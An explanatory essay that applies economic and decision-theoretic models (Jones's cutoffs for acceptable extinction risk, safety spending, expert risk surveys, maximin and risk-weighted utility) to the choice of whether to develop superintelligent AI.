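American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million. If that person has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. Jones (2023), in the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes this ratio as

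v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where c is yearly consumption, u(c) is the utility (roughly, wellbeing) that a person gets from it, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit. Death counts as zero.

For u(c), Jones uses a function that is standard in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The number γ (gamma) determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ at 1, or "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and an extra dollar adds half as much utility for someone who is twice as rich. With γ at 2, it adds a quarter as much. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that v equals 6 at today's consumption.

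If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so utility is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows, but never reaches it. In the cutoff formula, S is then 6 and V is at most 7, so even infinite wealth tomorrow, compared with staying at today's level for ever, would justify a risk of at most one in seven. If γ is 3, utility can rise only from 6 to 6.5. With log utility there is no upper limit, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, which is one reason he takes the higher values of γ seriously.

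### Choosing how long to run the AI

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Every year it runs, it also has a constant chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, and then switches the AI off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount for ever after. Society picks the T that maximises

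e^(−δT) × u(e^(0.1T)),

the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of the survivors.

One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a probability δ of losing lives worth v times consumption, so society should continue as long as δ × v is below 10%. If δ is 1% and v starts at 6, the expected loss in the first year is 6% of consumption, and continuing is well worth it. But v rises as people get richer, and when it reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain.

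How soon that happens depends on γ. With log utility, v rises so slowly that people must become 55 times richer before it reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. With γ at 2, they stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, they stop after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2%.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year already costs 12% of consumption, and society should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The turning point is a risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off. Nobody can measure the real risk to within a factor of two, yet a change from 1% to 2% can shift the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never using the AI.

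The 33% risk maximises expected utility, but it is not the highest risk worth accepting. With log utility, people who are 55 times richer have a utility of 10, so a single gamble for those riches would be worth taking at any risk below 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Choosing the best T raises expected utility only from 6 to 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, so society would be running a one-in-three risk of extinction for an improvement of about 12%.

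Jones notes that an extra dollar matters more to the poor, so they have more reason than the rich to gamble. With γ at 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept an annual risk of up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much as the average should refuse anything above about 0.8%. Jones also warns that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

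### Taking a single risk

The second model is closer to the choice between a limited future and superintelligence. Society either forgoes AI forever or adopts it and accepts a single, immediate risk that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve mortality, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The highest risk worth accepting is 1 minus the ratio of total utility without AI to total utility with it.

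| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the talk *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) rounded these results to 33% for log utility, 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3, and 25% for a γ of 3 if AI halves mortality. The working paper's figure for a γ of 2 is more than twice his rounded figure, but still far below the figure for log utility.

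Infinite wealth hardly raises the cutoffs in the lower rows, because of the ceiling. They are also lower than the one in seven mentioned above, because people without AI keep getting richer too. For a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, Jones derives

cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/r),

where g is growth without AI and r is the rate at which the future counts for less, here 2% a year. With γ at 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. The first factor is how far below the ceiling people are today, as a share of the ceiling. The second reduces it because ordinary growth will close much of the gap anyway.

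The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling. Jones says it is measured in the same units as extinction risk, since a person loses the same remaining years whether cancer or AI kills them. Mortality makes up half of the 2% discount rate, so halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%. This raises the value of a constant benefit of 1 a year from 1/0.02, or 50, to 1/0.015, or about 67. Longer life alone therefore gives a cutoff of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, and a person with a γ of 3 would accept nearly as much risk without extra wealth from the AI as with it.

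Doubling life expectancy adds only a third to the total because most of the extra years are far in the future, and Jones discounts future years. Without discounting, and with a fixed number of births each year, he finds that a doubling would justify a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom's figure is even higher, at 97%, because he assumes a much larger gain in years and counts every year equally.

### One person's answer

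In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 0.02. If catastrophe has a value of zero, a parameter of 0.02 means that he values a world without those answers 98% as much as a world with them.

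Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% is a cutoff that reflects how much he wants the prize, though some readers took it for his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. When a blogger asked him about the danger, he separately gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. On its own, that would put him at his limit. But he gave a similar or even higher probability that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

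He weighs the risk against gains in knowledge, while Jones weighs it against wealth and longer life, so the similarity between his 2% and Jones's lower cutoffs is partly a coincidence. His answer does show that someone enthusiastic about science who was working at OpenAI at the time can still have a low cutoff.

### How far to trust the cutoffs

The choice of γ matters most. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts the γ that researchers measure in people at around 1.5, a value Jones leaves out. With 10% growth and unchanged mortality, a γ of 1.5 gives a cutoff of about 10% in Jones's second model, roughly twice the cutoff for a γ of 2 and less than a third of the cutoff for log utility. These measurements come from choices about ordinary gains and losses, so they are weak evidence of how much people would benefit from being 55 times richer, when money might buy things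 that don't exist yet.

In Jones's model, the limited future is ordinary life with 2% growth and no improvement in mortality. A real one could be better or worse. Suppose that narrow AI and ordinary medical research halved mortality without superintelligence. With γ at 3 and 10% growth after success, Jones's formula then gives a cutoff of 1.6% instead of 26.5%, because the gamble no longer offers extra years of life. If they achieved half of that reduction, the cutoff would be 16%. By contrast, a ban that ended economic growth but left mortality at 1% on both paths would raise the cutoff from 1.9% to 7%. The 25% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the longer lives require superintelligence, which anyone citing it should be ready to defend.

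Growth without AI also matters in the first model, where Jones assumes it is zero. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds 2% growth in the years when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, this cuts the best time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. If utility curves more sharply, society may never switch the AI on.

The second model includes people not yet born but gives most of them very little weight. Discounted at 2% a year, everything that happens more than two centuries from now contributes about 2% of the total. Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, and the result then depends on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff for a γ of 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. It approaches zero as the discounting disappears, because extinction would destroy an immense future that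 greater wealth could improve only slightly. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer.

The 91% cutoff is based on the assumption that humanity will never get those longer lives unless it takes the gamble. If slower research would produce the same medicine a century later, taking the gamble now would gain one century of benefits but risk those of every later century. The cutoff would then be close to zero, as in the astronomical-waste argument. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

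Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Adding that judgement would lower the cutoffs. Adding risk weighting would lower them too, because all the caution in his model currently comes from diminishing marginal value.

The cutoff also depends heavily on assumptions about population. When harsimony lets AI speed up population growth as well as economic growth, the cutoff rises from the original 30% to 52%. If each extra person adds less value as the population grows, the cutoff is 36% or 8%, depending on how sharply that value falls. These differences are larger than most disagreements about the danger itself.

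He also considers a society that applies such a cutoff at several turning points. If it accepted four separate gambles, each with a 25% risk, it would have only a 32% chance of surviving all of them. The cutoff therefore has to apply to the combined risk of all the systems that developers plan to launch, because launches that each fall below it could together exceed it.

### Paying to make the gamble safer

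Spending on safety could bring a risk that is above the cutoff down to an acceptable level. In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

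How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes that with x spent on safety the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how well the money works. In his main case, δ₀ is a 1% risk that arrives after ten years and φ is one half. He sets α so that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the figure falls to 5.9%.

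Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1%, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. In a third, it was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations, and counting them as one extra population the size of today's raises the average to 18.4%.

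The case for spending something on safety is robust because it doesn't depend on a high risk or on concern for people not yet born. The exact percentages are much less reliable. Jones had no data on how well safety spending works, and he ended his talk by asking what evidence there is. Spending also may not lower the risk enough. If AI carries a 10% risk and spending can remove at most half of it, the remaining 5% is still slightly above the 4.9% cutoff when γ is 2 and AI doesn't lengthen lives.

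### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Jones's cutoffs are only useful next to an estimate of the actual risk. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A journal published the work in October 2025, but the answers date from 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* from that month in 2025 mentions a 2024 repeat of the survey whose results were still to come.

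The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers raises the mean to 16.2%.

Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their answers were much closer together, with a median of 10%, and nearly all gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. He does not treat the answers as independent evidence, because the models were probably trained on published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters or experts.

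Answers vary greatly depending on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are likely to be more worried than most, and the added word "unimpeded" may have led them to picture AI development without any safeguards.

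Well-known individuals mostly give estimates between the typical researcher's and that audience's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both were estimating the chance that things go catastrophically wrong, which need not mean extinction.

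The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the predictions of experts on AI and other risks with those of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. Its 2022 tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the experts put it at 12%. Estimates differed much more in the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group's estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'.

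The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked experts how likely a catastrophe is by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and how likely if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a probability five times as high in the second case.

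| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Kauk | 241 language models, 2026 | The same | Median 10%, middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at Harvard | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60% |
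| Hadshar | Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% and 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 sceptics and concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Only some of these events match the catastrophe in Jones's model, in which everybody dies. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would be the worst in recorded history, but the survivors could recover. Permanent disempowerment might leave everyone alive, with a life that some people would value well above zero and others below zero.

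### Only the extra risk counts

Most published estimates are for the total risk from AI, whatever anyone decides. The choice depends on how much of that risk a government would avoid by taking the limited future instead. Let p again be the total chance of catastrophe on the risky path and q the chance on the limited one. The extra risk is then

e = (p − q)/(1 − q),

the chance that going ahead ruins a future which would otherwise have survived. The gamble has the higher expected value when e is below 1 − S/V, the original cutoff. This is the same test as comparing p with the higher cutoff that allows for a fragile limited future. The mistake is to mix the two by comparing the total risk with the original cutoff, which makes the gamble look worse than it is.

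The 2026 panel comes closest to measuring e. Its slow-progress world resembles a limited future, so comparing it with the rapid world puts the extra risk of an AI-related catastrophe at (10% − 2%)/(100% − 2%), or about 8%. Other dangers should count too. In the rapid world, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The institute doesn't give that total for the slow world, but the experts attributed roughly 30% of the risk there to AI, which suggests a total of about 7%. On those rough figures, the extra risk from all causes is about 9%, close to the figure for AI alone.

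An extra risk of 8% is above Jones's cutoffs for a γ of 2 or 3 if AI only brings wealth, and far below them if it also halves mortality. But the catastrophe the panel considered is milder than extinction. If a quarter of such disasters eventually killed everyone, the extra risk of extinction would be about 2%, almost exactly the cutoff for a γ of 3 if AI only brings wealth. The experts also compared worlds in which progress happens to be slow or fast, whereas governments that forced it to be slow might create new dangers, such as conflict over enforcement.

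If a country would be the only one to stop, going ahead may add much less risk than the total. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it goes ahead and 8% if it stops while its rivals continue. Going ahead then adds only 2 percentage points. The benefit of going ahead shrinks too, because the country's citizens could probably use medicine that the rivals' AI discovered. The added risk and the benefit both have to be measured against the same alternative, in which the country stops and its rivals continue.

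The extra risk could even be negative, as Aaronson's two estimates suggest. If AI had a 2% chance of causing human extinction and a 3% chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen, going ahead would make humanity safer.

### When the estimates fall on both sides

Suppose the cutoff is 4.9% and, for simplicity, that published estimates are of the extra risk. The sceptics' 0.12% is below the cutoff, which supports going ahead, while the concerned group's 20% is above it, which supports refusing. A decision-maker who follows expected value can still choose by averaging the estimates, weighted by how much credence each deserves, and comparing the result with the cutoff. The average is enough because the value of the gamble falls in a straight line as p rises.

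Weighting the two groups' estimates equally gives an average risk of about 10%, which is too high to go ahead. To go ahead, the decision-maker would have to give the concerned group less than about a 24% chance of being right, or less than 9% if the cutoff were 1.9%. At a cutoff of 26.5%, both groups should favour going ahead, so their disagreement about the probability doesn't affect the decision. Before trying to settle a dispute about risk, it is therefore worth checking whether the estimates fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

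The average must be a mean, not a median. With a cutoff of 10%, the gamble would be acceptable using the researchers' median of 5% but not using their mean of 16.2%. The mean is right if every answer is equally credible, but it depends heavily on people who answered 70% or more, some of whom may have thought carefully while others guessed.

If the two groups are reading the same evidence with different errors, many forecasters would replace the simple mean with the geometric mean of the odds, which combines 0.12% and 20% into about 1.7%. If only one group has understood the problem, the simple mean of 10% is better. The second case seems to fit AI more closely, since people disagree about how AI systems will behave, not just about how to read the same data.

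Knowing which expert to trust would not remove all the doubt. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

More evidence is most valuable when the estimates fall on both sides of the cutoff. In the running example, where V is 100, S is 80 and the cutoff is 20%, suppose the extra risk is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. The average is 22.5%, so the gamble is worth 77.5, less than the 80 from the limited future. If tests could reveal the true risk first, the government would go ahead when it was 5% and refuse when it was 40%, for an expected value of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80, or 87.5. The tests would be worth 7.5 points, minus whatever is lost by waiting for them. If the two possible risks were 25% and 40%, the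 same tests would be worth nothing, because the government would refuse either way.

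## Choosing how much weight to give the worst outcomes

Every cutoff so far relies on expected value. Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes lower the acceptable risk if the limited future is secure, but can make the gamble the better choice if it isn't. One philosopher has used such rules to question whether preventing human extinction is a good idea.

### Good trades that end badly

Someone who consistently maximises expected value can end up accepting extreme risks. In the Lifespan Dilemma, which Yudkowsky based on an argument by Wei Dai, a person starts with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. A trustworthy stranger offers to increase the promised lifespan from L years to 10^L years in exchange for multiplying the person's chance of survival by 0.999999. This looks like a good trade, as does each further offer on the same terms.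 After about 2.3 billion trades, the person has one chance in 10^1000 of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die within the hour. According to *Lifespan Dilemma*, a LessWrong wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, refusing seems to require either giving up expected utility maximisation or putting a ceiling on utility.

A government could face the same temptation with successive generations of AI. Suppose each new generation makes the future ten times as good and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Every launch multiplies the expected value by 9.9, so the rule favours every launch. The chance of surviving a hundred launches is 37%, and the chance of surviving five hundred is about 0.7%.

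Other decision rules have trouble here too, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show with a similar story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives her a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, their word for the fanaticism described earlier. It may be timid, so that sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability. Or it may imply that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

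However sensible a timid rule sounds, following it means rejecting at least one change that looks like an obvious improvement. Suppose the rule implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The first offer could be changed so that, if the 10% chance comes good, it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives the other time. Hardly anyone would turn that down. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes in total, the smaller number is zero and the offer is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives. The timid rule implies that this is no better than the original offer, so someone who follows it has to reject at least one of the changes.

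Wilkinson (2020) accepts fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on certainly preventing one death from malaria or on research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people would save the life. Wilkinson doubts that their intuition is reliable, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. That is a fair point, but the same weakness could lead people to dismiss a 1% chance of extinction, so it isn't only a reason to doubt cautious intuitions.

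Wilkinson also answers the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argued that people live only once and can't count on their luck averaging out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so long shots will work out for the world overall even if they don't for each person. This reply works much better for charity than for superintelligence, because donors can back thousands of long shots and let the successes make up for the failures, while a civilisation destroyed in one attempt can't make another. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, has since argued that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality without giving up one of three very plausible principles.

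A government can leave this dispute unsettled for most purposes, because few people think superintelligence has only a tiny chance of going well. Even a 90% risk of catastrophe leaves a 10% chance of success. For the same reason, ignoring tiny probabilities would do little to make a government cautious. A government that ignored probabilities below one in a million could still accept a 99.99% risk of extinction if the possible benefit were large enough. A ceiling on value would prevent this, but it has the difficulties described earlier. A rule against trading off probability and value would also prevent it.

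### Looking only at the worst case

The best-known rule of that kind is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the limited future is certain, its worst outcome is worth 80 and the gamble's is worth 0, so maximin favours the limited future. It does so whether the risk of extinction is 30% or one in a billion, so its acceptable-risk cutoff is zero.

Few people would live by such a rule, since it would stop them from crossing a road to meet a friend. The political philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable only in the unusual case where the person choosing has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and faces alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to say when precaution is reasonable,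 adding that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

We have good reason to distrust the probabilities for AI. There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk, and the concerned forecasters mentioned earlier put it more than 150 times higher than the sceptics did. But that disagreement affects the decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Maximin therefore has most appeal when they do and nobody can tell which to believe.

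The condition that people care little about further gains is much more doubtful. Aaronson, who would accept a risk of at most 2%, comes close to meeting it. A patient whose disease only superintelligence could cure in time cares a great deal about further gains, and a total utilitarian cares even more. Maximin also adds little when the condition is met. If the limited future is worth 98 out of 100, maximizing expected value already means rejecting any risk above 2%, so the two rules differ only for smaller risks.

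Most people could hardly accept extinction, but Rawls's argument also requires the cautious option to secure a tolerable minimum. A limited future that could end in nuclear war or permanent dictatorship doesn't secure one. Suppose the worst outcome of the limited future is a tyranny worth −100, while the worst outcome of the gamble is painless extinction, worth 0. Maximin then favours the gamble, even if extinction is 99% likely and the tyranny has a one-in-a-million chance. If the same tyranny is the worst outcome of both paths, maximin ranks them equally.

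Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would let a government disregard the one-in-a-million chance of tyranny. But the government would then have to decide how likely an outcome must be to count as realistic, which brings back the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid. For AI, maximin is most defensible for people who value the limited future almost as highly as success and have good reason to think it secure, but they hardly need the rule to choose that future.

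### Settling for good enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. If a government decides that any future worth at least 75 is acceptable, it can choose the limited future, which is worth 80, without knowing whether superintelligence would bring a future worth 100 or 10^45. This is an advantage because V is probably the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. A satisficer could also refuse the first trade in the Lifespan Dilemma because an 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years is good enough. That refusal is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense and has the drawbacks they describe.

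But a gamble can also be good enough. At a 10% risk, its expected value is 90, which passes too, so the rule permits either choice. The government could instead require at least a 95% chance of a future worth 75 or more. The gamble then passes only if its risk is 5% or less. But a limited future with a 10% chance of failing doesn't pass either, and if no option is good enough, satisficing provides no way to choose. Maxipok avoids this problem because it sets no minimum chance of success.

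A satisficer may also pass up improvements that require no sacrifice. A government that adopted the first acceptable ban might miss an equally safe version that allowed narrow AI to look for new medicines. The government would do better to use the standard to rule out unacceptable options and another rule to choose among the rest. The result would still depend on where it set the standard. Raising it from 75 to 85 excludes the limited future, and people who disagree about how good that future is will also disagree about where to set the standard.

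### Weighting by rank

Maximin ignores everything except the worst outcome. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues for a less extreme caution, in which policy gives more weight to worse consequences but still gives some to better ones. She offers this as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It leads to similar recommendations in many cases but pays more attention to the drawbacks of precaution.

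Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. Let their values be u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The option is worth

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or better, P₃ the probability of getting the third-worst or better, and r a function that turns each probability into a weight. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

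Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the idea with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 species at one nature reserve, and equally likely to see 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, yet choosing the first seems perfectly rational. With r(x) = x², the second is worth only 0.5² × 100, or 25. Diminishing marginal value, the source of all the caution in Jones's models, can't explain her choice, because her hundredth species pleases her as much as her first.

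In the running example, the gamble is now worth (1 − p)² × 100. It equals the limited future's 80 when 1 − p is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894, so the cutoff falls from 20% to about 10.6%. More generally, if catastrophe is worth zero and r(x) = x^k, the cutoff is

1 − (S/V)^(1/k).

How much extra weight a reasonable person may give the worst outcomes is a matter of judgement. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that someone may care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half, though this is close to the limit. The table gives the cutoffs for several attitudes up to that one, with V set to 100 and C to 0.

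| Exponent k | Weight of the worse half compared with the better half | Cutoff if S = 80 | Cutoff if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | Equal | 20% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1.8 times | 13.8% | 78% |
| 2 | 3 times | 10.6% | 68% |
| 2.58 | 5 times | 8.3% | 59% |

Even the most cautious attitude to risk in the table lowers the cutoff by less than the gap between the cutoffs for a limited future valued at 10 and one valued at 80. So people who disagree about how good a world without superintelligence would be can't expect to resolve their disagreement by agreeing on an attitude to risk.

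Some real choices seem to require risk weighting. In the Allais paradox, which Mogensen describes, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximise expected value, but risk weighting can allow both. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2, and r(x) = x². The first lottery is then worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million. In the second pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million only about 0.012. Whether these choices are rational is still disputed. Some theorists explain them by the regret a person would feel at losing a sure million, which can be counted in the value of the outcome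 while still maximising expected value.

Risk weighting doesn't restrain someone who thinks the prize is vast. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, unless utility has an upper limit, risk weighting is as reckless as expected value, because r(p) is above zero whenever p is, and a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero. With the figures from Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument (V = 10^45 and S = 10^16), squaring the probabilities still leaves the cutoff within about three parts in 10^15 of 100%.

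### When caution favours the gamble

Risk weighting gives extra weight to the worst outcomes of every option, including the limited future. Suppose that a ban on superintelligence has a 5% chance of ending in a permanent tyranny worth −100 and is otherwise worth 80. With r(x) = x², it is worth

−100 + 0.95² × 180,

or about 62. A gamble with a 15% risk of extinction is worth 0.85² × 100, or about 72. The cautious government should therefore take the gamble. The 5% risk of tyranny has raised its cutoff from 10.6% to 21%.

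The gamble also has the higher expected value in that comparison, 85 to 71, so risk weighting hasn't changed the ranking. It can if the tyranny is bad enough. If the tyranny is worth −500 and the gamble has a 50% risk of extinction, expected value favours the limited future by 51 to 50, but risk weighting favours the gamble by 25 to about 23. The gamble becomes the cautious choice, even with that risk of extinction, because the limited future includes a small chance of something much worse.

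Somebody who finds that absurd might object to the −500, since not everyone agrees that any tyranny could be so much worse than everybody's death. As with expected value, the choice also depends on which path is more likely to lead to such outcomes. A 5% chance of the same −500 outcome on the risky path would make the gamble the worse choice again.

### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew takes this reasoning much further to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. Longtermists usually defend these priorities by appealing to expected value. Pettigrew accepts their account of what is good for the sake of argument and replaces only the decision rule.

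His model has four possible futures. He measures value in years of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure, and the probabilities apply if nobody intervenes.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderfully for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity lasts long but lives are mixed, or has a shorter happy future | 10^11 | About 99% |
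| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century after mediocre lives | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | Ten billion people at a time suffer for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which peacefully and painlessly raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. On expected value, the Happy Future Fund is far better than doing nothing, because it adds the equivalent of about a billion years of wonderful life. Saving a hundred young children with the same money might add around 7,000 years of ordinary life.

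With r(x) = x^1.5, the order reverses. The Quiet End Foundation is best, doing nothing comes next and the Happy Future Fund is worst. This is only moderate caution. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would take 35 certain species over an even chance of 100. It has a large effect here because the long happy future is so unlikely. Its one chance in 100,000 shrinks to a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's one chance in ten million grows to a weight of 15 in 100 million. The miserable future therefore counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely in the model.

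Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any initial probability of extinction, and for larger or smaller changes in that probability. With an exponent of 1.5, the calculation would again favour preventing extinction if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. With an exponent of 1.6, the argument for extinction holds even if they made it eight times as good.

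His conclusion is much more fragile if the happy future is more likely than he assumes. If both futures are more likely but misery remains a hundred times less likely than happiness, an exponent of 1.5 favours preventing extinction once the chance of the long happy future is above roughly one in 10,000. With an exponent of 2, the threshold is about 1%. People who would gamble on superintelligence usually think a wonderful future is much more likely than that, so they can accept a good deal of risk weighting without wanting humanity to end.

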